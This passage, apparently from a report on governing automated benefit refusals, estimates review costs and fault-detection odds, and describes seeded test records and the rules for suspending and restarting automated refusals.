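Applicants also read the records. The refusal letter lists each amount the software counted as income, so Ms Arden can see the €220 of back pay without asking for her file.

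At half an hour a record, the quality unit needs 1,200 hours a year. The lawyer and internal audit might add 200. The total is less than one full-time post, or about 50 seconds for each decision the agency makes. The estimate leaves out complaint staff, whom the agency has to employ anyway.

Suppose the back pay fault enters the software on 1 March and wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, about 83 a month. If the quality unit recognises every fault it sees, it has a 78% chance of finding this one in the March sample and a 95% chance of finding it by the end of the April sample. If the unit recognises only four faults in five, the chance of finding it by the end of the April sample falls to 91%. If 2% of the people affected complain, the agency would have received three letters by then. Once a reader has understood the fault, staff can search the records for every refusal with a back pay entry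 and reread only those.

A fault in 0.1% of decisions is harder to catch. The random records would have about an 83% chance of including an affected decision within a year, and reviewers could easily dismiss a single odd file. The agency would depend more on complaints and on the monthly samples from small groups.

Internal audit also adds 20 invented records with known faults to the quality unit's queue each year. If the unit finds 16, its readers catch about 80% of faulty records, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate. The agency can use this estimate to judge whether a month with no reported faults means the software worked well or the readers missed faults.

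The senior owner is the director of benefits, whose name is on the agency's website. The director must answer each finding in writing within five working days and can suspend automated refusals at any time. The head of the quality unit can also suspend them, for up to ten working days, without the director's consent. Only the director can restart them, and must give written reasons, which go to the external auditor. The ten-day limit is meant to contain the disruption in case a nervous unit head halts the system over a trivial fault.

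A suspension stops only the refusals. The software continues to grant allowances, and officers decide the remaining cases by hand. With 30,000 refusals a year, they would have about 120 cases per working day. At half an hour per case, the agency would need about eight trained officers. If it has not arranged for them beforehand, the director will be under heavy pressure to let the software keep issuing refusals.
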